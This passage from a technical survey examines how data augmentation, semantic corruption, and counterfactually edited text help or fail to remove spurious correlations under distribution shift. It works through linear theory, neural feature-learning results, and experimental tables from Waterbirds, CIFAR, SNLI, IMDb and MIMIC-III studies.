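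Camelyon17 is still difficult without such pretraining. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a DenseNet-121, the architecture Gao and colleagues used, from scratch with only random flips as augmentation. The network's accuracy was about 97% on the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% on two others. Pretraining doesn't remove every difference between hospitals. *PRISM* (2026) tested eight pathology models on transfers between the Camelyon17 hospitals and found that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, depended mostly on the test hospital.

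### Masking core features less than noise features

Lin and colleagues reach a related conclusion about random masking in linear regression. In their Corollary 2, k of the p features are core features, which affect the outcome, and the rest are noise. Each core feature is masked with odds ψ₁ and each noise feature with odds ψ₀, where the odds are β/(1 − β) for a masking probability β. The masking is rescaled so that it is unbiased on average.

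If the core features have the lower masking odds, or the odds are equal, the estimator's bias satisfies

bias ≲ A²/(1 + A²) · signal variance, with A = ψ₁ + (ψ₁/ψ₀)(p − k)/n

The ratio ψ₁/ψ₀ matters most when features outnumber examples. With 1,000 examples, 10,000 noise features and a few core ones, masking every feature with probability 0.2 gives an A of 10.25 and a bound of 99% of the signal variance, ignoring constant factors. Masking core features with probability 0.01 and noise features with probability 0.5 lowers A to 0.11 and the bound to 1.2%. Masking noise features more heavily makes them less useful for fitting the training labels, so the model puts more of its weight on the core features.

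If core features have higher masking odds than noise features, the bound on the bias becomes the whole signal variance, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. Lin and colleagues describe this as a sharp transition in the bound, but the actual error need not jump. With unlimited data and uncorrelated features, a mask that hides core features with probability 0.1 gives an error of 1% of the signal variance, even if it hides noise features half as often.

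The two masking rates also can't be too far apart. For the error to vanish as the data grow, Lin and colleagues require ψ₁/ψ₀ to be much larger than 1/n and much smaller than n/p. The lower limit keeps the augmentation covariance in the sample close enough to its expected value. (The approximation term printed in the corollary seems to have the ratio upside down, since it would shrink as the two rates moved apart.)

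Like Lin and colleagues' other bounds, Corollary 2 doesn't cover deployment shift, so it doesn't show that masking would remove a spurious correlation.

### Destroying the core feature to find the spurious one

It can also be useful to damage the core feature deliberately. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, call this a "semantic corruption". If nobody can recognise the bird in an altered photograph, a model that still predicts "waterbird" better than chance must be using something else, such as the water. The developer can then correct for whatever that model has learned:

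1. Alter each training input so that the core feature is unrecognisable.
2. Train a first model, the biased model, to predict the label from the altered inputs.
3. Train a second model on the original inputs, giving each example the weight p(y)/p(y | altered input), where the biased model supplies the denominator.

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of them have the matching background. If the biased model learns this correlation exactly, a bird with the matching background gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a bird with the wrong background gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. After weighting, birds with matching backgrounds and birds with wrong backgrounds each make up half the data, so the background no longer predicts the label. The second model never trains on the altered images.

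Formally, an alteration is a semantic corruption if its output is independent of the core feature given the spurious feature. In a small example from Puli and colleagues, the input has three coordinates, two equal to z and one equal to −z. The label is the position of −z, and z is the spurious feature. Shuffling the coordinates destroys the position but preserves z, so the biased model can learn all that z predicts about the label, but nothing more.

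Real corruptions are less exact, and Proposition 1 of Puli and colleagues bounds the resulting error in the weighted data by m·ε. The term ε is the root mean square difference between the biased model's probabilities and those based on the true spurious feature. The factor m is large if the biased model sometimes gives the correct label a very low probability. A developer without labels for the spurious feature can't measure ε.

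A corruption can fail in two ways. If it also destroys the spurious feature, the biased model predicts no better than chance, the weights are all about equal when classes are balanced, and the second model is the same as one from ordinary training. If it leaves part of the core feature intact, the weighting also weakens the relation between that part and the label, so the second model may learn to ignore useful information. When in doubt, corrupting too much therefore seems safer than corrupting too little.

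Puli and colleagues tested several corruptions on a version of Waterbirds and on chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the positive training images came from one collection while 90% of the healthy ones came from another. For both datasets, the test set reversed the correlation found in training. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Alteration used for the biased model | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays |
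|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Shuffling small patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Masking the centre | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Removing low frequencies | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Removing bright pixels | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Adding Gaussian noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random cropping | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| Biased model given the true background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |

On Waterbirds, three of the corruptions did almost as well as the true background labels. The selected centre mask covered 196 × 196 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so the biased model received only a frame 14 pixels wide. That was evidently enough to tell water from land. Random cropping did much worse, probably because it often leaves the bird visible.

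The approach also works with text. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Puli and colleagues shuffled groups of words to train the biased model. They used a different correction method here, which makes the second model concentrate on examples that the biased model gets wrong. On a test designed to expose reliance on word overlap between the sentences, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 68.4%, close to the 69.3% they got with known spurious features. Hiding the first sentence raised it to only 65.2%. They had expected hiding to do worse than shuffling, because a biased model that sees only one sentence can't detect word overlap, the spurious feature in that test.

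### What the developer has to know

Every method here uses information beyond the inputs and labels, and Puli and colleagues prove that some such information is necessary. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions that differ only in how the spurious feature relates to the label, and some predictor is 90% accurate on all of them. But if the algorithm is trained only on inputs and labels from one of these distributions, its accuracy on some other one will be no better than chance. This is because two families can share a training distribution but differ in which feature is spurious.

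| Method | Required knowledge |
|---|---|
| Generic augmentation | Which alterations leave the label unchanged |
| Domain-invariant augmentation | Which features vary between domains |
| Copy-Paste on iWildCam | Outlines of the animals, and which cameras have recorded each species |
| Stain Color Jitter on Camelyon17 | That stain colour is irrelevant, and how each dye absorbs light |
| Copy-Paste on BirdCalls | When and at what pitch each call occurs, and the region of each microphone |
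| Non-uniform masking | Which features affect the outcome |
| Semantic corruption | An alteration that destroys the core feature and leaves the spurious one |

In practice, semantic corruption also requires some information about the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues chose the patch size and other settings using validation data in which the spurious correlation was absent or corrected. For the text experiment, they used 1,000 examples from the same source as the test data. Assembling either kind of data usually requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

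Non-uniform masking requires knowing which features affect the outcome, and a developer of a linear model who knows this exactly can often delete the other features instead. Masking is more useful when the developer is unsure, since lightly masking a noise feature does less harm than deleting a core one.

Semantic corruption and targeted augmentation could also treat habitat differently. Shuffling the patches of a camera-trap photograph would hide the animal's shape but leave the colours and textures of a forest or savanna. The biased model would learn which species live in each habitat, and the weighting would remove that relation from the training data along with the spurious ones. A developer who wants to keep habitat information would need a corruption that destroys both the animal and the habitat but preserves the details of each camera's view.

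## Do the linear results carry over to neural networks?

A linear model learns only the weights on a fixed set of features. A neural network also has to learn the features themselves by adjusting the weights in its inner layers, and training may stall before it has learned all the useful ones. In the linear setting of Lin and colleagues, the squared-error solution depends on the augmentation only through its mean and covariance, whereas a network's solution also depends on which features it learns first.

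Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. A common loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's output times the label. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). This factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.0067 at m = 5, about 75 times smaller. Once the network gives most examples a large m using easy features, little gradient remains for learning the hard features.

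*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this can happen in a two-layer network. The core signal is an exclusive-or, meaning the label depends on whether two binary features agree, and neither predicts it alone. The data also contain a simpler spurious feature that is linearly related to the label. During training, this spurious feature eventually suppresses the core one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tries to prevent such outcomes without augmentation. Its method blocks the main directions in the network's weights after each round of training, so that the network has to learn new features in the next round.

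### A race between learning and memorising

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) studies how augmentation changes the order in which a network learns features. In one example, most cows in a set of photographs face right. A network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left. Mirroring the photographs makes both directions equally common.

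Their mathematical model adapts the "multi-view" model of Allen-Zhu and Li. Each input consists of patches, and the label y is 1 or −1. One patch contains y·v_k, where v_k is one of K orthogonal core features. A share ρ_k of the examples has feature k. Another patch contains a random noise vector, different in every example, with typical length σ_ξ.

The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the results. It raises small filter responses to a power q of at least 3, so a response that starts slightly larger grows much faster. If σ₀ is the typical size of the initial weights, then, ignoring constants,

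time to learn feature k = 1/(ρ_k · σ₀^(q−2))

time to memorise one example's noise = n/(σ_ξ^q · σ₀^(q−2))

Memorising is faster than learning a feature when nρ_k, the number of examples with the feature, is well below σ_ξ^q. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and σ_ξ^q is 50. The network learns a feature that occurs in 500 of them. If another feature occurs in only 5, the network memorises those 5 by their noise, and further training then barely teaches it the feature.

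The augmentation adds K − 1 altered copies of every example. Each copy replaces the core feature with a different one but keeps its relation to the label. For example, y·v₁ becomes y·v₂. The alteration also rearranges the noise, so a copy's noise hardly resembles the original's. With K = 10, the 1,000 examples become 10,000, and every core feature occurs in 1,000 of them. The threshold for learning a feature is still about 50 examples, so the network now learns all ten.

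Repeating the rare examples unchanged would not have this effect, because it would make their noise and their core features more common at the same rate. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) derives a similar result for a related model, in which k exact copies of an example make the gradient towards its noise k times larger.

Shen and colleagues prove two theorems for data with one common core feature and several rare ones. Both describe the network when it first classifies all its training data correctly by a fixed margin. A network trained with augmentation then has close to zero error on new examples. A network trained without it has learned none of the rare features, and its error is at least about half the share of examples that have a rare feature. If half of all examples have one, the error is at least about 25%.

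The theorems don't rule out an unaugmented network learning the rare features with more training. They also apply only when the patch dimension d is extremely large. Shen and colleagues give sample parameters that satisfy their assumptions as d grows, but at d = 1,000,000 these give only about 95 training examples and two core features, neither rarer than the other. The theorems are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect in a real network.

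The same parameters show that a network can need augmentation where a linear model doesn't. Shen and colleagues compare the network with a simple linear predictor, which averages the training inputs after multiplying each by its label. This predictor learns feature k if ρ_k is above σ_ξ²/√(nd), while the network needs ρ_k to be above about σ_ξ^q/n. With the sample parameters, the rare features clear the linear threshold but not the network's. (This comparison leaves out a weak misleading signal in the background patches, which the full model includes and which defeats linear models.)

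### Why spurious features can become harder to learn

Shen and colleagues extend the argument to spurious features, though without a formal proof. A spurious feature grows at a rate proportional to the gap between its frequencies in the two classes. Suppose the classes are balanced, and water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. The gap is 0.9, and the network learns water as fast as it would learn a core feature of the same strength that occurs in 45% of all images. A core feature in 9% of images would take five times as long. (The formula that Shen and colleagues print for the spurious feature has an extra factor of n, which doesn't follow from their own derivation.)

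If augmentation turns the spurious feature into m equally common versions that don't resemble one another, each version has 1/m of the original gap and takes m times as long to learn. Augmentation can therefore work even if the spurious feature still predicts the label perfectly, as long as the model learns it slowly enough for the core features to lower the loss first.

They tested this idea on cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10. Each photograph is 32 pixels high and wide. The team generated one row of random pixel values and added it to some of the training images, always in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. A share p of the images received the row. The test images didn't contain it. The team trained a ResNet20 network on three versions of the data:

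- No augmentation: the central 28 × 28 pixels of each image.
- Random cropping: a random 28 × 28 section, which moves the whole picture, including the added row.
- Random row position: the added row moves up or down by at most two pixels, and the rest of the image stays the same as without augmentation.

In one arrangement, the row was at height 15 for cats and 16 for dogs. A shift of up to two pixels could place it at heights 13 to 17 for cats and 14 to 18 for dogs. These ranges overlap so much that the row's height is a weak predictor of the class, and test accuracy with either augmentation stayed about the same for almost every value of p.

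The other arrangements, with the row at heights 9 and 22 or 12 and 19, test the theory better. The ranges no longer overlap, so the row still identifies the class in every affected image. Both augmentations could still improve test accuracy, and random cropping sometimes helped more than moving the row alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that cropping also moves core features and makes their rare versions more common.

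Moving the row is a targeted augmentation, and random cropping is a generic one. In the linear model of Gao and colleagues, generic augmentation changed only noise features, but here random cropping also happens to disturb the spurious feature. The test is also fairly mild, because it removes the row instead of reversing its relation to the label.

Another experiment supports the idea that the balance of core features matters. It used small artificial images in which the core feature could appear at any of 15 positions. Adding correctly labelled examples that all had the feature at the same position either lowered accuracy on balanced test data or left it unchanged, unless the noise was very strong.

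### Removing and mixing parts of images

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the multi-view analysis to augmentations that hide part of an image or mix two images. In the paper's model, each class has two core features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify the class. Most images show both features clearly, but a few show only one.

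A three-layer network trained without augmentation provably learns only one of the two features for each class, and which one depends on the random initial weights. It therefore misclassifies nearly half of the test images that show only one feature. If the augmentation sometimes weakens one of the features enough, the network learns both and classifies almost all test images correctly.

The result for mixing is different. If mixing weakens the original features by at most C₂ and strengthens features of other classes by at most C₃, the network's total response to the core features grows by a factor of at least

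0.6/(0.6 − C₂ − C₃)

This is 3 when C₂ and C₃ are both 0.2. The stronger response helps when the test images are noisier than the training images, but doesn't change accuracy on ordinary test images. Combining removal and mixing gives both benefits.

The theorem for mixing requires C₂ + C₃ to be below 0.6, so that the original features remain stronger than the added ones. Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, doesn't always meet this condition. Li and colleagues show that its loss is equivalent to keeping only one image's label and drawing that image's share of the blend from a distribution weighted towards larger shares. In a common version of Mixup, which originally draws the share uniformly between 0 and 1, the labelled image still makes up less than half of the blend a quarter of the time.

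On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 network reached 63.7% accuracy without augmentation, 69.3% with random cropping, 67.4% with Mixup and 71.5% with CutMix, which both removes and mixes parts of images. The ranking fits the theory, but the size of the gains is harder to explain. In the theory, removing parts of images helps only with images that show one feature, and their share of the data shrinks toward zero as the number of classes grows. Mixing images without removing parts shouldn't improve accuracy on ordinary images, yet Mixup added 3.7 points. The test photographs may be closer to the theory's noisy images than to its ordinary ones.

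None of the features in this model is spurious. If the two features of a class were the bird and the water, and both always predicted the label in training, then by the same argument, augmentation that removes features would make the network learn both. This would improve a network that would otherwise have learned only the water, but worsen one that would have learned only the bird, because hiding the bird forces the network to use the water.

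### Flat minima and robustness

A minimum of the training loss is "flat" if small changes to the network's weights leave the loss nearly unchanged. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon) argues that augmentation leads to flatter minima, which make a model more robust to distribution shift.

They assume that the augmentation preserves the label and can produce every input within some small distance of the original. Adding Gaussian noise to an image meets this condition. Mirroring doesn't, because it produces only one alternative. The argument has three steps:

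1. A small change to the input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights, and vice versa.
2. If a network has zero loss on all the altered copies around each example, it therefore also has low loss for a range of nearby weights. The least flat solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the least flat solution without it.
3. A flatter solution has a tighter upper bound on its loss under a new distribution.

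The second step compares worst cases, so it does not show that training finds a flatter solution with augmentation than without. The bound in the third step also contains a term equal to half the paper's measure of the difference between the training and test distributions, and augmentation doesn't change this term. For Waterbirds, where 95% of training birds but only 50% of test birds have the matching background, the term is at least 0.45. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound therefore allows a high error even if the minimum is very flat.

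Yoo and Yoon tested five augmentations on images with added corruptions such as blur. The table compares the share of altered copies that were very close to the original with the resulting error. (The cut-off for "very close" is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so the two shares are not comparable with each other.)

| Augmentation | Close copies, CIFAR-10 | Corruption error, CIFAR-10 | Close copies, ImageNet | Corruption error, ImageNet |
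|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | – | 69.4% |
| AugMix | 9.6% | 15.2% | 3.2% | 69.3% |
| RandAugment | 3.9% | 19.7% | 1.0% | 66.9% |
| PixMix | 0.2% | 10.6% | 1.7% | 61.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 31.9% | 3.1% | 56.7% |
| StyleAugment | 0% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 75.5% |

Augmentations that produced almost no close copies didn't help, which fits the theory. Among the others, the share of close copies poorly predicted the benefit. PixMix had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 even though it produced few close copies, and AugMix produced the most close copies on ImageNet but hardly changed the error.

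None of these tests involves a known spurious feature. Small changes to a photograph usually leave the background recognisable, so a network could rely on the background and still have a flat minimum.

### When generic augmentation leaves the spurious feature in use

*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where the developer has labelled data from a source distribution and unlabelled data from the target distribution, on which the model will be used.

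The small linear model has 5 core coordinates and 20 spurious ones. In the source data, every spurious coordinate equals the label, while the core coordinates contain a weaker signal of total size 0.5. In the target data, the core signal is the same, but the spurious coordinates are random noise with variance 1. Supervised training on unlimited source data gives the spurious direction about nine times the weight of the core direction, and the model's accuracy on target data is 52%.

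This baseline has no augmentation, but the linear theory can predict what augmentation would do. Elsewhere in the model, Garg and colleagues use a generic augmentation that multiplies every coordinate by its own random number between 0 and 1. If a developer used it for supervised training with squared error, and the core signal were spread evenly over its five coordinates, target accuracy would rise to 73%. The core features' share of the average prediction on the source data would rise from about 1% to 12%, but the spurious features would still account for the other 88%.

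In self-training, the current model labels the unlabelled target data and is then trained further on those labels. In this example, the first labels are little better than chance and depend mostly on the spurious features, so self-training makes the model rely on those features more.

Contrastive pre-training learns features without labels by bringing the features of two altered copies of the same input close together while keeping the features varied. Garg and colleagues apply it to a mixture of source and target data and prove that if the spurious coordinates are noisy enough in the target, pre-training amplifies the core features more than the spurious ones. A classifier trained on the new features still uses some of the spurious signal, but its labels for the target data are good enough for self-training to remove most of it. In their simulation, combining pre-training with self-training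 reached nearly perfect accuracy.

They also trained networks from scratch on eight image benchmarks. Every method used strong generic augmentation, including flips, crops, blanked-out patches and RandAugment. The table gives the average accuracy on target data.

| Method | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training | 48.9% |
| Self-training | 57.0% |
| Contrastive pre-training | 62.4% |
| Contrastive pre-training, then self-training | 67.6% |

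Much of the benefit came from unlabelled target images. When contrastive pre-training used only source images, average accuracy was about 54%, or 60% with self-training afterwards. Adding self-training to contrastive pre-training raised accuracy by less than one point when the source and target distributions were the same.

These benchmarks involve shifts such as new subtypes of a class or a change from synthetic to real images, and their spurious features are unknown. Strong augmentation still leaves a large problem under these shifts, but the evidence that a spurious feature causes it comes from the small model. Garg and colleagues note that ordinary supervised training would succeed in that model if an augmentation altered only the spurious features, though developers rarely know enough to design one.

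### Which linear results have a counterpart?

The closest counterpart to the linear results concerns how clearly each feature survives augmentation. Lin and colleagues rank features by λ^aug, the ratio of the variation in the mean augmentation to the variation among the altered copies. Garg and colleagues find that contrastive pre-training keeps the directions where the mean augmentation accounts for the largest share of the total variation. That share is λ^aug/(1 + λ^aug), which rises with λ^aug, so the ranking is the same. Garg and colleagues prove their result for linear features and have only experimental evidence for deeper networks.

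The linear result that bias can be harmless in classification also partly carries over to neural networks. Shen and colleagues' augmentation is biased because the average of an example's augmented copies contains all K core features, while the original contains only one. This bias is useful because it makes rare features more common without changing their relation to the label.

The sign-preservation result of Lin and colleagues requires only that the mean augmentation keep the sign of the core feature. None of these network theorems is equivalent to it. The closest, by Shen and colleagues, requires every copy to keep the correct relation between feature and label. Li and colleagues' condition on mixing also applies to individual copies.

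A theorem for neural networks could not simply apply the sign condition to each input. Suppose two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the label is their product, a form of exclusive-or. An augmentation reverses exactly one of them, chosen at random, in 60% of copies. Each input keeps its value in 70% of copies, so its mean over the copies has the original sign, but 60% of the copies have the wrong label. If the augmentation reverses both inputs together in half the copies, both means are zero and the sign condition fails, yet every label is correct. The relevant sign here is that of the product, a feature the network has to learn to compute during training.

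## Do edited text examples remove spurious cues?

Text has no close equivalent to cropping or mirroring an image, so researchers usually try to break spurious correlations in text by editing the wording. Some edits change a core feature and therefore the label, while others change only the spurious cue and keep the label. Researchers call both kinds counterfactually augmented data, because each edited text shows what the original might have been if one thing had been different.

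Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, give an example of each:

- Changing the label: the premise is that some students are inside a lecture hall, and the hypothesis "Students are indoors" follows from it. An editor changes the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise.
- Changing a cue: "the doctor ran because he is late" becomes "the doctor ran because she is late". Any label that doesn't depend on the doctor's gender stays the same.

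After the first edit, the word "students" occurs once with each label, so it no longer helps to predict the label. After the second, both genders occur with the same label. The first kind of edit requires knowing what determines the label but not which cues are spurious, while the second requires knowing the spurious cue.

### Edited film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues introduced the label-changing method. They paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They started with 2,500 IMDb reviews, inspected every edit and rejected about 2%. This left 1,707 pairs of original and edited reviews for training and 488 for testing.

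Simple models trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The editors did not change these words, so in the combined data each appears about equally often with both labels and no longer predicts the label.

The table gives accuracy for a Bi-LSTM, a small network trained from scratch, and for BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

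| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edits | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The same pool of workers wrote the edited training and test reviews, so some of the improvement may come from learning how these workers write. BERT distinguished originals from edits with 77.3% accuracy, which suggests that the edits have a recognisable style.

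Text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik and colleagues evaluated five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. In 14 of 15 comparisons, models trained on both original and edited reviews were more accurate than models trained on the same number of reviews, all original. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter.

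They also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The known cue in SNLI is the original writers' phrasing of the hypothesis, which often reveals the label without the other sentence. A model given only the hypothesis was 60.2% accurate after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on an equally large mixture of original and edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7% accuracy. For BERT, which was given both sentences, training on the mixture instead of the originals raised accuracy on edited pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% and lowered it on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

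### When editors change only some core features

A label-changing edit breaks the correlation between the label and everything the editor left unchanged, which can include core features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which two children are eating a pizza, so the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, numbers no longer predict the label in the edited data, and the model learns to ignore them.

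Their linear model has two groups of core features, x₁ and x₂, and a group of spurious features, x_s. Each equals the label y, which is 1 or −1, times a mean vector (μ₁, μ₂ or μ_s), plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. An edit adds −2yμ₁ to x₁, which moves it to the average position of the other class, and reverses the label. It leaves x₂ and x_s unchanged. In the combined data, x₂ and x_s therefore have no correlation with the label, and least squares gives the weights

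without edits: (μ₁, μ₂, μ_s) / (1 + ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖² + ‖μ_s‖²)

with edits to x₁: (μ₁, 0, 0) / (1 + ‖μ₁‖²)

If the edits also covered x₂, the model would keep both core groups and drop only the spurious one. When the edits leave out x₂, the model drops it for the same reason that it drops x_s.

Whether incomplete edits help depends on how much of the core signal they change. Suppose the core and spurious signals are equally strong, with ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖² = ‖μ_s‖² = 1, and let m = ‖μ₁‖² be the share of the core signal that editors change. Joshi and He measure a model's error as the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the best model that uses only core features, on test data in which x_s is pure noise. This error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) with them.

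| Share of core signal edited, m | Mean squared difference | Wrong classes if x_s becomes noise | Wrong classes if x_s reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.167 | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Incomplete edits are therefore worse than none when m is below 0.5 and x_s becomes noise. Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a threshold of 0.767, but its proof omits the correlation between x₁ and x₂. If the spurious correlation reverses instead, the model without edits does no better than chance, and editing even a quarter of the core signal clearly helps.

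### Experiments with different types of edit

To test this idea, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with a model trained on the same number of originals. Each column of the table shows results on a test set made with one type of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
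|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase changes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word swaps or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit and usually lowered it on other types. Training on insertions also improved accuracy on deletions, perhaps because a deletion reverses an insertion. Training on phrase changes, a broad category that overlaps with several others, transferred better to other types of edit.

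The harm was much smaller when edits made up less of the training data. When 10% of 7,000 training examples were edits, models trained with any of the three types of edit scored slightly higher than those trained on the originals (72.9% to 73.4%, against 71.4%) on a test set that combined all types.

The results were also milder in question answering. Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training examples in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with edited examples. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on every type of edit, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantifiers. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered it from 65.8% to 63.2% on word swaps and from 69.0% to 66.7% on phrase changes.

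Using more types of edit also improves accuracy on text from new sources. On MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied sources, accuracy rose as the SNLI training set included more types of edit, with its size fixed at 1,400 examples. With all types included, training on edits beat training on the same number of originals only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Pretraining also reduced the value of edits. With the full set of edits, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, against 59.7% with originals, while RoBERTa scored 70.0%, against 73.8% with originals.

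Minimal edits may be part of the problem, since they encourage simple, repetitive changes. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews while keeping them similar to the originals. In some settings, training on these larger edits produced better sentiment classifiers than training on human edits.

### Edits can strengthen other cues

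Editing can also create or strengthen a spurious cue. A quick way to turn a true hypothesis into a false one is to insert "not". Contradiction was already the most common label among SNLI hypotheses with a negation word, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased its majority. They then tested the models on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contained a negation word but did not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on the original examples and 55.7% after training with edited examples.

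The edits also strengthened the correlation between word overlap and entailment. When nearly all the words of a hypothesis occur in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows from it. It is unclear how much this hurt, because both models were less than 10% accurate on a test set where high overlap is misleading.

### Rewriting clinical notes in another caregiver's style

In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) edit text to change a cue while keeping the label. They want to predict a patient's condition from clinical notes. Hospitals tend to send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a model can guess the condition from the caregiver's writing style, but this fails in a hospital with different staff.

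In Feder and colleagues' causal model, the condition Y determines a note's medical content, the caregiver C determines its style, and content and style together produce the text. Only the relation between C and Y changes from one hospital to another. The ideal training set would contain a version of every note by each of the K caregivers, all with the original label. Style would then be independent of the condition. Feder and colleagues prove that the best classifier for such data also has the lowest possible worst-case error over all relations between caregiver and condition.

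Nobody has these K versions, so they have to be estimates. A language model that simply imitates a caregiver's notes may copy more than style. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the imitation may include a false reading. Feder and colleagues reduce this risk by matching patients on their label and on other records, such as medications and lab results. They have two methods:

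- Difference-in-differences, a technique from economics, works on numerical representations of the notes. It takes an earlier note from the patient's stay and adds the change between the earlier and final notes of a matched patient whose final note the other caregiver wrote. This assumes that both patients' notes would have changed in the same way.
- In the prompting method, a language model rewrites the text in the style of matched examples.

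### Comparison with reweighting

A developer who knows who wrote each note could instead reweight the original notes, much as Puli and colleagues do, with the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y, c) for each one. Rare combinations then get large weights. Feder and colleagues compare bounds on the error when caregiver and condition are independent. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ for N training examples:

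reweighting: weighted training error + √(2d₂ log(1/δ)/N) + d_∞ log(1/δ)/N

augmentation: training error on all versions + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ_aug

Here d₂ should be the average squared weight and d_∞ the largest weight. D is the average distance between the distributions of generated and true notes, and λ_aug is the extra error that the best classifier for generated notes makes on true notes. D and λ_aug are both zero if the generated notes are perfect.

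Suppose there are two conditions and two caregivers, all equally common, and each caregiver writes 95% of the notes for one condition. The weights are 0.53 for the usual combinations and 10 for the exceptions, so d₂ is 5.3. Reweighting then needs about ten times as many examples as perfect augmentation to make the square-root term equally small. At 99%, d₂ is about 25. (The formula that Feder and colleagues print for d₂ seems to have the two distributions the wrong way round. It could never exceed 2 in this example, although the weights grow without limit.)

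More data shrinks both sampling terms but does not change D or λ_aug. With enough examples, reweighting should therefore outperform inaccurate augmentation, provided that every combination of caregiver and condition appears in the data.

In the main experiment, Feder and colleagues trained models to identify clinical conditions using MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, and tested them on notes from other hospitals. Difference-in-differences raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. It beat reweighting and three other methods for learning under distribution shift. Asking a language model for extra examples without matching was less effective than any of these. But on new notes from MIMIC-III itself, it was the only method that helped.

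The prompting method was tested on restaurant reviews. In one version of the data, a correlation of 0.72 was created between the rating and whether the review mentioned food, and that correlation was then changed in the test data.

| Method | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Extra examples without matching | 80% | 62% |
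| Prompting with matched reviews | 84% | 75% |

### What if the generated text is inaccurate?

Feder and colleagues studied inaccurate counterfactuals in a simulation where the spurious attribute had eight values and they could calculate the correct edit exactly. They made the edits inaccurate by moving the spurious feature only part of the way to its new value. This lowered accuracy, more so when the spurious correlation was strong. But even then, edits that covered only a fifth of the distance on average gave better results than reweighting.

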